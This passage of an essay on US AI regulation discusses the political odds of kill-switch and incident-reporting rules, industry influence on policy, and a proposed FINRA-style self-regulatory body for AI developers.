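New powers of this kind have some chance of passing in the United States. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks large majorities from both parties might support kill switches and mandatory incident reporting. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and Democrats will have 56 and at least 250.

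### Industry influence

All these designs give AI companies a reason to influence the people who write and apply the rules. Companies can do this while sounding reasonable, because they employ many of the experts and run many of the tests. Casper and colleagues note that a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. A legislator reading the article would have wanted to know about those ties, even though they don't make it wrong.

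Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a self-regulatory organisation for the AI industry, modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Such a body could hire specialists and update its tests faster than Congress can. But if its members chose its leaders and funded it, it might set triggers that none of them expected to reach. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and an AI version would need similar oversight.

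Companies can also gain from strict rules. A large developer can afford a compliance department, while a new competitor may not be able to, and prof serious warns that rules about speculative harms can protect established firms. Industry support is therefore a poor test of whether a rule is good. It is more useful to ask who runs the tests, who sees the raw results and who can order a halt, and to make sure the developer doesn't hold all three roles.
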